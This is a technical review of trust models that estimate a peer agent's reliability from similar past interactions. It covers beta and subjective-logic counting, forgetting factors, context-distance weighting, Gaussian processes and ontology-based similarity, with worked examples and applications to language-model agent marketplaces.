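# Trust models that learn from similar past interactions

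## What a trust model records and how one outcome changes it

A trust model is a procedure for estimating, from a record of past dealings, how likely an agent is to do what another agent needs from it. The agents may be people, companies or programs. The agent deciding whether to trust is the *truster*, and the agent it assesses is the *peer* (many papers write "trustee"). Computer scientists have built such models since the early 1990s, mostly for open networks, where strangers come and go and nobody enforces their promises. Courts are little help in online trade because, as Jøsang and Ismail observed in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), it is often unclear whose law applies, and suing often costs more than the contract is worth.

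File sharing and online markets were the classic settings. Someone who downloads a file from an unknown computer learns only afterwards whether it carries a virus, and a buyer usually pays before seeing the goods. Since 2025 the same problem has come up for language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks on their own. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe future networks in which such agents hand each task to whichever agent has the right skill, or buy the skill from it. They say these markets would need reputation management, among other things. Smaller versions already exist. According to *MiniRep* (2026), several platforms rate language-model agents from past outcomes, and customers of Amazon's AWS Marketplace can rate the agents on sale there.

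A truster relies on past interactions because a peer's own answer about whether it can do a job is unreliable. According to *Trust and Matching Algorithms for Selecting Suitable Agents* (Osman, Sierra and colleagues, 2011), the peer may be lying, may sincerely believe it can do something that it does badly, may have misunderstood the request, or may lose its connection halfway through.

Each entry in the record has two parts. The *outcome* is the result of one interaction, recorded as success or failure or as a score from 0 to 1. The *context* is a formal description of the interaction, covering the task, the peer's role, the size of the order and the conditions. Outcomes of the truster's own dealings with the peer are *direct evidence*. Other agents can also pass on outcomes or opinions, and an estimate that pools many agents' reports is the peer's *reputation*. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust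 and Reputation Systems*, notes that someone with private knowledge of a person can reasonably trust them despite a bad reputation, and that first-hand experience typically weighs more than hearsay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes trust from reputation slightly differently, treating reputation as the public history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task, so an agent with a high overall reputation can still fall short for one high-stakes job.

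A decision to rely on a peer depends on the consequences as well as the peer's estimated reliability. In Jøsang's example, most people would refuse to climb down a worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire. The rope is equally likely to snap both times, but staying put is more dangerous in a real fire. Most trust models only estimate reliability, and "trust" below means the estimated probability that the peer will succeed.

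### The beer seller and Marsh's three kinds of trust

Osman and colleagues say that a trust model should rate a seller with a good record in beer as more trustworthy for wine than for fish. A single overall score cannot show this difference because it is the same for both products.

Stephen Marsh, who built one of the first computational models of trust, separated three things that such a score runs together. *Basic trust*, $T_x$, is the truster $x$'s general disposition, which comes from everything that has ever happened to it. *General trust*, $T_x(y)$, is what $x$ thinks of a particular peer $y$ with no task in mind. *Situational trust*, $T_x(y,\alpha)$, is how far $x$ trusts $y$ in situation $\alpha$. Marsh's own example, in the later textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations*, is his brother, whom he trusts a great deal and would not let near the controls of a plane. The values run from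 −1 up to, but not including, +1, and the situational kind is a product of three factors:

$$\text{situational trust} = \text{gain}\times\text{importance}\times\text{estimated general trust}$$

Gain is what the truster stands to get from the situation, and importance is how much the situation matters to the truster. Marsh leaves open how to estimate the third factor. At a first meeting, the truster has no other information, so general trust equals basic trust. Later, one option is to average the trust values from similar past situations with $y$.

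That average is a crude form of the main idea in the rest of this report. It includes a past situation only if it is similar enough, and it gives all included situations equal weight, so beer would have to be treated as either fully relevant to wine or not relevant at all.

In *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation*, Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths implement Marsh's three kinds of trust using a separate history for each task type. Situational trust is the number of successes minus the number of failures, divided by their sum. If the truster knows the peer but has never used it for this task, it uses general trust, which is the average over the task types for which it has a history with that peer. If it has never dealt with the peer, it uses a fixed initial trust, which corresponds to Marsh's basic trust.

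This is easy to compute, but it works badly for the beer seller because it switches to a number that is the same for wine and fish when the truster has no record for wine. Another weakness is that the ratio is +1 both for one success out of one and for a hundred out of a hundred. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths store the number of interactions as a separate measure of confidence, but the truster needs an estimate that itself accounts for the amount of evidence.

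### Counting successes and failures

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) compares a peer with one good outcome in two interactions to a peer with 100 in 200. Both have the same success rate, but a sensible truster would be more sure of the second peer's rate. The standard way to account for this difference is the beta model of Jøsang and Ismail.

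The beta trust model assumes that the peer succeeds with some fixed probability $p$, which the truster does not know. Before any evidence, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of each value proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. The result is a beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. It gets narrower as the evidence grows, and its mean is $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$.

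Jøsang's subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that may be uncertain, expresses the same thing with the ignorance in plain view. The truster's opinion has three parts that add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

These are belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the *base rate* $a$, is the trust that a peer gets before there is any evidence about it, and it settles how much of the uncertainty counts in the peer's favour:

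$$\text{trust}=b+a\,u$$

A peer with 8 successes, 2 failures and a base rate of 0.5 has a belief of 8/12, or 0.67. Disbelief and uncertainty are 2/12 each, or 0.17. Trust is 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.75, a little under the raw success rate of 0.8, because the 2 in the denominator acts like two imaginary outcomes that pull the estimate towards the base rate. When the base rate $a$ is 0.5, the result is always the mean of the beta distribution.

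The base rate matters less as the record grows. For the peer with 8 successes and 2 failures, lowering $a$ to 0.1 gives a trust of 0.68 and raising it to 0.9 gives 0.82. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the same two base rates give 0.79 and 0.80. A designer can fix $a$ by hand or learn it from comparable peers, but the choice mostly affects trust in newcomers.

How far does one more outcome move the estimate? A little algebra answers that. If trust now stands at $t$ after $n$ outcomes, and the next outcome has score $x$ (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), then

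$$t_{\text{new}} = t+\frac{x-t}{n+3}$$

After each interaction, the estimate moves a fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, and the fraction shrinks as the record gets longer. A stranger's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one success. The peer with 8 successes and 2 failures goes from 0.75 to 0.77 after another success, or to 0.69 after another failure. For the peer with 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure lowers the estimate only from 0.794 to 0.786. This slow response benefits good peers, but it also benefits peers that intend to turn bad.

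The uncertainty $u$ depends only on the number of outcomes, so five successes and five failures leave the truster exactly as uncertain as ten successes. Wang and colleagues think this is wrong. They measure certainty by how far the beta curve has moved from the flat line it started as, and on their measure certainty falls when the evidence conflicts. The examples below use $u$ because it makes the arithmetic much easier.

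### Forgetting

The weak point of the beta model is that fixed $p$. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) stress, the model is static: the peer's chance of success never changes. Real sellers change owners, and software gets updates. The usual patch is to forget. Before adding the new outcome, the truster multiplies both old counts by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r \leftarrow \gamma r + x,\qquad s \leftarrow \gamma s + (1-x)$$

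With $\gamma=0.95$ and one outcome per period, an outcome from ten periods ago has 0.60 times the weight of a new one, and an outcome from twenty periods ago has 0.36 times the weight. Over an unlimited history, the weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)=20$, so in that sense the truster has a memory of about twenty periods.

Jøsang and Ismail tried the scheme on a peer that succeeds 25 times in a row and then fails 25 times. A truster that never forgets ends with an estimate of 0.5, which doesn't match the peer's behavior in either run. A forgetting factor of 0.95 would bring the estimate down to about 0.24.

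Forgetting limits how certain the model can become. The counts can never add up to more than 20, so uncertainty never falls below 2/22, or 0.09, and trust in a peer that has not failed once in ten thousand dealings stays just below 21/22, or 0.955. Faster forgetting lowers this ceiling. With $\gamma=0$, only the latest outcome counts and trust cannot exceed 2/3. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, applies the beta model to language-model agents that negotiate with each other over repeated episodes. The language model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code does the forgetting and computes the trust values. Those values stay between 1/12 and 11/12 because the memory holds at most ten outcomes' worth of evidence.

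No single factor suits all peers. A low factor follows changes quickly but discards evidence about peers that never change, so Wang and colleagues let the factor adjust automatically to how changeable each agent has been.

Age is also only a stand-in for whether the old outcome is relevant to the present one. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues point out in *Reputation assessment*, a review of the field, that an old interaction in the same context can be highly relevant, while one from a completely different context is unlikely to be, however recent. They suggest that a measure of context similarity can replace the recency weight.

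### An outcome as a fraction of a count

Their suggestion needs no new machinery, because forgetting already makes the counts fractional. An outcome with a weight of 0.36 adds 0.36 to a count, and the formulas for $b$, $d$ and $u$ work as well with fractions as with integers. Jøsang and Ismail allowed for this from the start. In their system, a half-satisfied buyer can report 0.5 of a success and 0.5 of a failure. The sum of the two numbers is the weight of the report, so a report of 0 and 0 is the same as no report. They also proposed giving more weight to transactions of higher value, so that many trivial sales would not dominate the rating. Wang and colleagues note that the total evidence can be greater than zero but less than one outcome. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses fractional counts, in that a language-model agent scales down what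 other agents report before adding it to its own counts.

For contexts, the recipe is as follows. Give every past outcome $i$ a *similarity weight* $w_i$ from 0 to 1, which expresses how much it counts for the present decision. Then set

$$r=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad s=\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)$$

and go on as before. Where the weights come from is a separate problem, and most of the answers involve some distance between contexts. For now let the weight be 0.8 between beer and wine and 0.2 between beer and fish. Both figures are invented. The seller has made eight good beer sales and nothing else, and the base rate is 0.5.

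| Weight of each beer sale | Successes counted | Belief | Uncertainty | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (beer tells nothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 (fish) | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 (wine) | 6.4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 1 (beer again) | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

So the eight beer sales add 1.6 successes to the seller's record for fish. The resulting trust of 0.72 lies between the 0.50 of a truster that ignores beer sales and the 0.90 of one that treats all goods alike. The seller is also trusted more for wine than for fish, as it should be.

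A success with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the success count and nothing to the failure count. The remaining 0.8 is evidence the truster does not have. Counting it as failure would give the seller 1.6 successes and 6.4 failures, and therefore a trust of 0.26 for fish, which wrongly treats selling good beer as a bad sign.

If the seller then delivers one lot of bad fish, that failure has a weight of 1 because it is exactly on topic, and trust for fish drops from 0.72 to 0.57. After the same failure, a truster that had counted the beer in full would be at 0.82, and one that had ignored the beer would be at 0.33. The beer deliveries give the truster an initial estimate for fish, and evidence from fish deliveries gradually outweighs them.

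However, direct experience quickly outweighs borrowed evidence only while there is little borrowed evidence, because the weight limits what each outcome contributes but not the total. A hundred good beer sales at a weight of 0.2 count as 20 full successes, which puts the seller's trust for fish at 0.955 before anyone has bought fish from it. One bad fish delivery lowers that only to 0.91. Only a weight of zero removes this effect.

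### Relevance against quantity

Setting it to zero, and keeping a separate record for each context, is a reasonable option, but it leaves few outcomes in each record. A truster with a hundred outcomes from one peer has an uncertainty of 0.02. If those outcomes are spread evenly over twenty task types, each type has five, and the uncertainty within a type is 0.29. If the truster also divides each type by, say, five order sizes, each record has one outcome and an uncertainty of 0.67. Even a hundred dealings with a single peer is a lot in a network where peers come and go.

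Forgetting old outcomes makes the problem worse. If one of the twenty task types comes up every twentieth period, with $\gamma=0.95$ as before, the weight of each outcome shrinks to 0.36 by the time the next outcome of that type arrives. The weighted total for that type never exceeds about 1.6 outcomes, so a peer that has never failed at the task cannot score above 0.72.

The truster can thus have a little evidence that is strictly relevant or a lot that is only partly relevant. This is the statistical trade-off between variance and bias. A truster that is strict about which interactions count as similar gets estimates that change sharply with every outcome, while a more lenient one gets steady estimates of the wrong quantity.

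Language-model agents make this trade-off harder. *MiniRep* calls their reliability highly task-dependent, and *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes it as varying from one collaboration to another. This variation is a reason to use narrow contexts. But these agents take on an open-ended range of tasks, so a narrow context will often contain no past interactions.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) takes a strict view of which past work counts. It proposes a framework for marketplaces of software-engineering agents that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In its example, two agents bid to audit a financial contract that handles 10 million dollars. The first has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, plus ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The second has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success, and 30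 security audits with 85% success under expert review. An overall score favours the first agent, but the paper disregards the debugging records entirely and prefers the second.

Chishti and colleagues' preference for the second agent looks right, but under the beta formula, giving debugging even a small weight as evidence of auditing skill would reverse it. On its 30 audits alone, the second agent has a trust of 0.83. If debugging counts towards auditing at a weight of 0.2 for both agents, the first agent is well ahead, at 0.91 against 0.84. This leaves out the first agent's ten security tasks, for which Chishti and colleagues give no success rate. The two agents are level at a weight of about 0.015, so anyone who counts a debugging task as even a fiftieth of an audit would have to hire the first agent if they went by trust value alone. Considering uncertainty as well helps at such low weights,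 where the first agent's is about 0.2 and the second's about 0.06. It no longer helps at a weight of 0.2, because the debugging record then amounts to a hundred full outcomes and the first agent has the lower uncertainty. In a case like this, a designer who sets the weight by feel is in effect choosing the agent, because the result depends almost entirely on that weight.

### Peers that work on the record

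The models described so far assume that a peer behaves well with a fixed but unknown probability. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's trustworthiness does not depend on the rewards or sanctions it might receive. But a peer that knows the formula can try to exploit it in several ways, including these four. In *collusion*, several agents coordinate their ratings or dealings to distort trust estimates. In a *Sybil attack*, one party operates many identities that appear to be independent agents. *Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Reputation laundering* means earning a good record in one kind of task to gain undeserved trust in another.

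Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings by combining honest sales with favourable ratings of each other. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through. The beta formula alone would not have protected the buyer, because the recorded ratings were good. Jøsang and Ismail did not address the problem of agents taking new identities. They assumed that some form of authentication would keep each agent to one name.

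## Weighting past outcomes by the distance between situations

The weights for wine and fish above were guesses, and a truster that handles hundreds of kinds of task cannot guess a weight for every pair. Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues proposed a general rule in *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling* (2006). They treat each context as a point in a space and give a past outcome less weight the farther its context is from the present one.

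The designer picks the features that matter, gives each one a dimension, and decides how to measure differences along it. The combined distance must be a metric in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, it is zero only between identical contexts, and the distance between two contexts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. It must also be the same in both directions, which is a problem when one task is harder than another.

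For each peer, the truster keeps a list of *reference contexts*, which are selected points in the space. In the simplest version it stores two numbers at each reference context $i$: a trust value $\theta_i$ and the total weight $W_i$ of the outcomes that have gone into that value. When an interaction in context $c$ ends with score $x$, the truster updates every reference context:

$$w_i=e^{-d(c,r_i)},\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\frac{W_i\,\theta_i+w_i\,x}{W_i+w_i},\qquad W_i\leftarrow W_i+w_i$$

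Here $r_i$ is the position of reference context $i$ and $d$ is the distance. The truster can then throw the outcome away. To decide about a new situation, it measures the distances again, this time from the new situation, and takes a weighted average of the stored values:

$$\text{trust}(c)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

All peers share one space and one distance measure, but each peer has its own reference contexts. Bradshaw and colleagues designed the scheme as an add-on, so any existing trust model that accepts weighted outcomes can supply the value at each point.

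### A relief shipment

Their example is an aid organisation that hires local carriers after a disaster. A shipment has three features: the sensitivity of the cargo, its size and the quality of the road. Medical supplies have a sensitivity of 5, food 1 and durable goods 0.2. Along each dimension, the distance is the absolute difference of the logarithms, so ratios count and not absolute amounts. Ten extra tonnes matter a lot on a 20-tonne load and very little on a load of thousands of tonnes. The total distance is a weighted sum:

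$$d=\alpha_1\left|\ln\frac{\text{type}_1}{\text{type}_2}\right|+\alpha_2\left|\ln\frac{\text{size}_1}{\text{size}_2}\right|+\alpha_3\left|\ln\frac{\text{road}_1}{\text{road}_2}\right|$$

The exponential turns this sum into a product and cancels the logarithms. Each feature contributes the ratio of the smaller value to the larger, raised to the power of its coefficient $\alpha$. With a coefficient of 1, a food delivery counts 1/5 = 0.2 towards a medical one, and a durables delivery counts 0.2/5 = 0.04. If the food load was 20 tonnes and the medical load will be 30, the weight falls to 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13. With a coefficient of 4, food counts 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 towards medical supplies, and durables count less than three millionths.

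Suppose a carrier has successfully delivered durable goods five times and food twice, and has failed on its only medical shipment. All loads and roads were alike. The truster has one reference context for each type of cargo, and all coefficients are 1.

| Reference context | Weighted successes | Weighted failures | Stored trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.6 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Food | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
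| Durables | 5.4 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

For another medical shipment, the query weights these stored values by 1, 0.2 and 0.04, which gives a trust of 0.49. This is higher than the 0.38 stored at the medical point because the procedure applies the distance twice, once when it records an outcome and again when it answers a query. Evidence from other cargo therefore counts for more than it would under the designer's weights alone.

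With a coefficient of 4, trust for the medical shipment drops to 0.005. A truster could reasonably regard the other deliveries as irrelevant, but one failure is weak evidence that this shipment will almost certainly fail. The plain weighted average has no base rate to moderate the estimate. Putting the same weights into the beta formula, without the second averaging step, gives 0.44 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.33 for a coefficient of 4.

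The missing base rate does more harm when all the evidence is remote. If the carrier had only its five durables deliveries, its trust for medical supplies would be exactly 1, whatever the coefficient, because the tiny weights cancel from the fraction. The beta formula gives 0.55 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.50 for a coefficient of 4. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that their approach inherently resists peers that build up trust on small contracts to exploit it on risky ones. The plain average does not protect against a carrier whose record contains only small contracts. A truster that wants this protection has to use the total weights $W_i$ when it answers a query, as well as when it updates.

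### Where to put the reference contexts

The obvious layout is a regular grid. In the transport example, an acceptably fine grid has 13 points along each of the three dimensions, or 2,197 points per carrier. The truster goes through all of them at each update and each query. A fourth dimension at the same spacing would raise this to 28,561.

Real shipments are not spread evenly over the space, because organisations tend to buy similar services repeatedly. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore prefer *leader-follower clustering*, which creates reference contexts only where there are data. If a new outcome lies within a cut-off distance of the nearest reference context, that reference context absorbs the outcome and shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the outcome becomes a new reference context. The designer chooses the cut-off but doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. Because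 the reference contexts shift gradually, they can follow inflation or seasonal change. In the transport simulation, about 12 reference contexts per carrier gave slightly better results than the grid's 2,197.

*CAMNEP* (Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2008) applied the clustered version to network security. The system looks for attacks in records of network connections, each of which happens only once and so has no history of its own. It stores trust at cluster centres and updates the centres near each connection with a score for how abnormal the connection looks. Four detection programs share their scores, but each measures distance by different features. A false alarm from one program tends to fall among well-trusted connections in the other programs' feature spaces, where it has little effect, while the connections of a real attack gather around the same centre. The system may therefore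 miss small attacks, a drawback that Rehák and colleagues accept.

### Simulated carriers and a wrong metric

Bradshaw and colleagues tested the model only in simulation. Carriers bid for shipments, and the organisation's final cost is the bid divided by the carrier's true reliability, to account for lost cargo. A carrier with a reliability of 0.8 that bids 100 therefore costs 125, a loss of 25. The tests ran for 60 periods and compared trust models that ignored context with the same models with reference contexts added.

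When reliability did not depend on the situation, all versions did about equally well, though the context-free models were slightly ahead because they learned faster from pooled data. When reliability depended strongly on cargo type, with a different best carrier for each type, the context-aware models did much better than the context-free ones and came close to the best possible choices fairly quickly. The best carrier for each cargo type soon dominated that part of the market. When reliability depended on all three features, the context-aware models learned more slowly but still solved the problem, and clusters did better than the grid.

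A further test kept this dependence on all three features but gave the truster the wrong metric, with coefficients of 4, 1 and 1 for type, size and road instead of 4, 4 and 4. When the truster is deciding about a ten-tonne delivery, a past one-tonne delivery counts a tenth as much as a past ten-tonne delivery under the wrong metric, and a ten-thousandth as much under the right one. The truster was therefore pooling outcomes from loads and roads that called for different carriers. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that the definition of the distance is crucial. They report the losses as curves, without summary figures, so it is hard to say how much the truster lost by using the wrong metric.

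A later test by other researchers gave less favorable results. Urbano, Rocha and Oliveira (2011), in *A Situation-Aware Computational Trust Model for Selecting Partners*, simulated a textile market in which 20 buyers chose among 50 suppliers for 60 rounds. Most suppliers had one weakness, such as short deadlines or large orders of a certain fabric. They failed 95% of the time in that situation and succeeded 95% of the time in others. With reference contexts, 86.0% of contracts succeeded, compared with 84.0% for a model that ignored context. The figures were 80.7% and 81.1% when a third of the suppliers were erratic, and 81.7% and 80.8% when suppliers could change their weakness halfway through. The standard deviations were between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the context-aware model had at best a small advantage. Urbano and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which learns from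 past outcomes in which situations each supplier fails, and it beat both models.

One supplier's record illustrates the problem. The supplier could not meet short deadlines. It failed all five of its short-deadline contracts and its one medium-deadline contract, but succeeded in all nine long-deadline contracts. Buyers using reference contexts kept giving it short-deadline work.

Urbano and colleagues coded short, medium and long deadlines as 1, 3 and 5, used logarithmic distances, and averaged the distances for fabric, quantity and deadline, which gives each feature a coefficient of one third. A long-deadline success then counts 0.58 towards a short-deadline contract. Leaving aside differences in fabric and quantity, the weights of the nine successes add up to 5.3 and those of the six failures to 5.7. A single weighted average therefore gives a trust of 0.48 for a task the supplier has failed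 all five times. With a coefficient of 4 for the deadline, the same record would give 0.003.

So the textile test is partly a test of a very lenient metric, under which no outcome weighs less than about 0.25. But Urbano and colleagues have a deeper objection, that even a team of experts tuning the distances might get them wrong. A supplier can fail in one context and succeed in another that looks almost the same, and these contexts differ for each supplier, so a single metric cannot represent them all. More data about a supplier help only if the weights fall steeply enough with distance to separate the two contexts.

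### From a weighted average to a Gaussian process

The reference contexts are a way of saving memory. A truster that kept every outcome could do without them and compute

$$\text{trust}(c)=\frac{\sum_j e^{-d(c,c_j)}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{-d(c,c_j)}}$$

directly, where $c_j$ is the context of past outcome $j$ and $x_j$ its score. Statisticians call this a kernel-weighted average. The *kernel* is the function that turns a pair of points into a similarity, here $e^{-d}$. With reference contexts, the result is still an average of past scores with weights that sum to 1, only somewhat more smoothed. In the relief example, the failed medical delivery has 51% of the weight, each food delivery about 15%, and each durables delivery under 4%.

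A *Gaussian process* uses a kernel differently. It treats the peer's ability as an unknown function $f$ over the whole task space and starts from a probability distribution over such functions, in which the values at any set of tasks are jointly normal. The kernel sets how strongly the values at two tasks are correlated. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, used this model to predict how far people trust a robot. After $n$ observed outcomes, the estimate for task $x$ is

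$$\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \text{trust}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+v(x)}}\right)$$

This version has a prior mean of zero. $k$ is the kernel, $v(x)$ is the remaining uncertainty about $f(x)$, $\sigma^2$ is noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The estimate is again a sum over past tasks weighted by similarity, but the coefficients $g_i$ come from (approximate) Bayesian updating and do not have to sum to 1. For a task unlike any in the record, every $k(x,x_i)$ is close to zero and trust stays near 0.5, so five deliveries of durables can no longer produce complete trust for medical supplies.

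The Gaussian process also limits how much outcomes in one situation can raise trust in another, however many outcomes there are. Under the beta formula, a hundred good beer sales at a weight of 0.2 raised trust for fish to 0.955. Suppose the abilities to deliver beer and fish have a correlation of 0.2, and a very long record has established the seller's success rate for beer as 97.7%. With $\sigma^2=1$, that rate corresponds to $f=2$ for beer. The best estimate of $f$ for fish is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, with a variance of 0.96, and trust for fish is $\Phi(0.4/1.4)$, or 0.61. Further beer sales cannot raise it, because the truster already knows the seller's ability to deliver beer and the remaining uncertainty is about fish.

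### How people carry trust from task to task

Soh and colleagues based their model on an experiment with 32 people. A one-armed robot performed household tasks live, and a self-driving car performed driving tasks in virtual reality. Each setting had 12 tasks in two categories, which for the household tasks were picking up objects and moving around a room. Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three test tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated their trust again.

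After the demonstrations, trust in household tasks of the same category differed from trust in the observed task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other category. Ratings also changed more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones. Soh and colleagues interpret the smaller change for dissimilar tasks as weak transfer between categories. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they measured the absolute size of the change, which would be positive even if the ratings only varied at random.

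Among people who had seen the car succeed, trust in easier driving tasks differed from trust in the observed task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. A distance metric alone cannot express this asymmetry, because the distance between two tasks, such as parking in an empty lot and parking between cars, is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues kept the symmetric kernel and changed the model's initial estimates. One version of their model starts with lower estimates for tasks that seem hard. Another starts with a few imaginary past outcomes, learned from the other participants' data, which raise or lower the initial estimates in different parts of the space.

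They then tested how well several models predicted trust in a task missing from the training data. The models' only information about each task was a set of numbers derived from the words of its description. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One changing trust value for all tasks | 0.195 | 0.222 |
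| Gaussian process | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary outcomes | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| The same, with a neural network correcting the updates | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Using the similarity between tasks improves predictions, and accounting for difficulty improves them by about as much again. In a separate test on people who were not in the training data, the basic Gaussian process did no better on driving than a single trust value (both had an error of 0.208), while the version with imaginary outcomes had an error of 0.176.

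All of these errors concern what people believe about a robot. The experiment is good evidence that people generalise by similarity and difficulty, but it doesn't test whether they are right to. To predict whether a peer will succeed, a truster has to fit the kernel to actual successes and failures.

### Too few features and too many

If the space lacks a feature that matters, two different situations fall on the same point. For example, if a carrier always succeeds by day, always fails at night, and drives equally often at both times, a truster that does not record the hour will settle on a trust of 0.5 for every trip. More data will only make the truster more confident in that number.

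In the robot experiments, Soh and colleagues' model predicted people's trust in a robot after they had seen it steer around obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon. The predicted trust was 0.86 for "go to the table", which is sensible, but it was also 0.83 for "navigate to the moon". The model's features came from word descriptions and held no information about what is physically possible, so it had no way to distinguish the moon from a reachable destination.

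Motives are a less obvious omission from measures of distance between tasks. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 200 people decide whether to leave a simulated drone in control. The participants watched it search for targets, then judged it for two new tasks without seeing results. Mapping needed the same ability as searching but didn't involve the same choice between safe and risky options, while fire-fighting involved that choice but needed a different ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the drone's ability shifted by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Their ratings of its appetite for risk shifted by 0.22 and 0.16. The differences between the two new tasks are small but statistically significant, and neither task is closer to searching in both respects.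 A truster would therefore need separate distances for what a peer can do and for what it is trying to do. The distance for intentions matters more in an open network than in a laboratory, where Soh and colleagues could assume that the robots were not deceptive.

Researchers still treat the choice of task as a source of error. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) uses a physical-assistance task and an information-gathering task, on the grounds that a single task can overstate or understate people's trust in a robot.

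Adding every feature that might matter doesn't work either, because weights multiply when distances are added. If two shipments differ by a factor of two on each of ten irrelevant features, and every coefficient is 1, the past outcome gets a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth. The truster then has almost no usable evidence, even though the shipments are the same in every way that matters. Taking the mean of the distances, as Urbano and colleagues did, avoids this but understates the differences that do matter. If two shipments differ fivefold on one decisive feature and agree on nine others, the past outcome still gets a weight of 0.85.

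Clustering reduces the memory needed in a space with many dimensions. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the speed of learning depends only on the part of the space that the data and queries occupy, so features that always vary together add little difficulty. Each feature that varies independently slows learning, and someone still has to set its coefficient.

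## Comparing promises by their meaning

A designer can take the distances from an existing vocabulary instead of choosing features and coefficients by hand. In computer science, an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that links its terms from general to specific, so that "wine" comes under "drinks" and "drinks" under "goods". In *Information-Based Agency* (2007), Sierra and Debenham combined an ontology with the notion of commitment in a design for negotiating agents, and used the two to bring trust, reputation and reliability into one framework. Osman and colleagues, including Sierra and Debenham, developed the idea into a full trust model, published in its final form in 2013.

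The model compares what a peer promised with what the truster then observed, rather than reducing the result to success or failure. If a seller has promised wine, the model assigns a probability to each thing the seller might send, such as wine, whisky or nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer gets whisky instead of wine and rates the seller "very good".

Each promise has five elements: the *interaction model* (a shared script for the whole interaction), the peer's role in it, the message the peer will send, the content it has promised for that message, and the *constraints*, which are the conditions it must meet before sending. The trust model focuses on messages because they are usually all a program can check. A program can verify that a seller sent a delivery notice, but not that the goods arrived. Users normally rate an interaction as a whole, and the trust model copies that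 rating to every promise in it, so a late delivery also lowers the rating of the seller's honest price quote.

### From words to promises

The similarity of two terms depends on two numbers. The path length $l$ is the number of links on the shortest route between them in the ontology. The depth $h$ is how far below the top the most specific term covering both of them lies. Osman and colleagues borrow a formula that Li, Bandar and McLean published in 2003:

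$$\text{sim}=e^{-\kappa_1 l}\,\tanh(\kappa_2 h)$$

The first factor shrinks as the path gets longer. The second rises from 0 towards 1 as depth increases, because terms near the top of an ontology are so general that even neighbours there have little in common. The parameters $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the strength of each factor.

In the paper's sample ontology, "boy" and "girl" are four links apart, on a path through "male", "person" and "female". "Person" is two levels below the top. With both parameters set to 1, the similarity is $e^{-4}\times\tanh 2 \approx 0.018$. "Boy" and "teacher" are six links apart, and their similarity is 0.002.

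These numbers depend on how finely the vocabulary is divided. If wine and whisky both come directly under "drinks", they are two links apart. If an editor then places wine under "fermented drinks" and whisky under "distilled drinks", with both categories under "drinks", wine and whisky are four links apart. Their similarity falls although nothing about the sellers has changed. Osman and colleagues accept that no measure suits every ontology and let users substitute their own.

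An element of a promise may have several keywords. To compare two elements, the model finds each keyword's best match in the other element and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and takes the mean of the two results. Suppose one interaction model has the keywords "e-response" and "flood", another has only "emergency", and their similarities to "emergency" are 0.8 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The average is 0.6 from the first to the second and 0.8 from the second to the first, so the result is 0.7. Because constraints must all hold, the model compares them using the minimum in each direction instead of the average. The same similarities then give 0.4 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.6.

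The similarity of two whole promises is a weighted product over the five elements:

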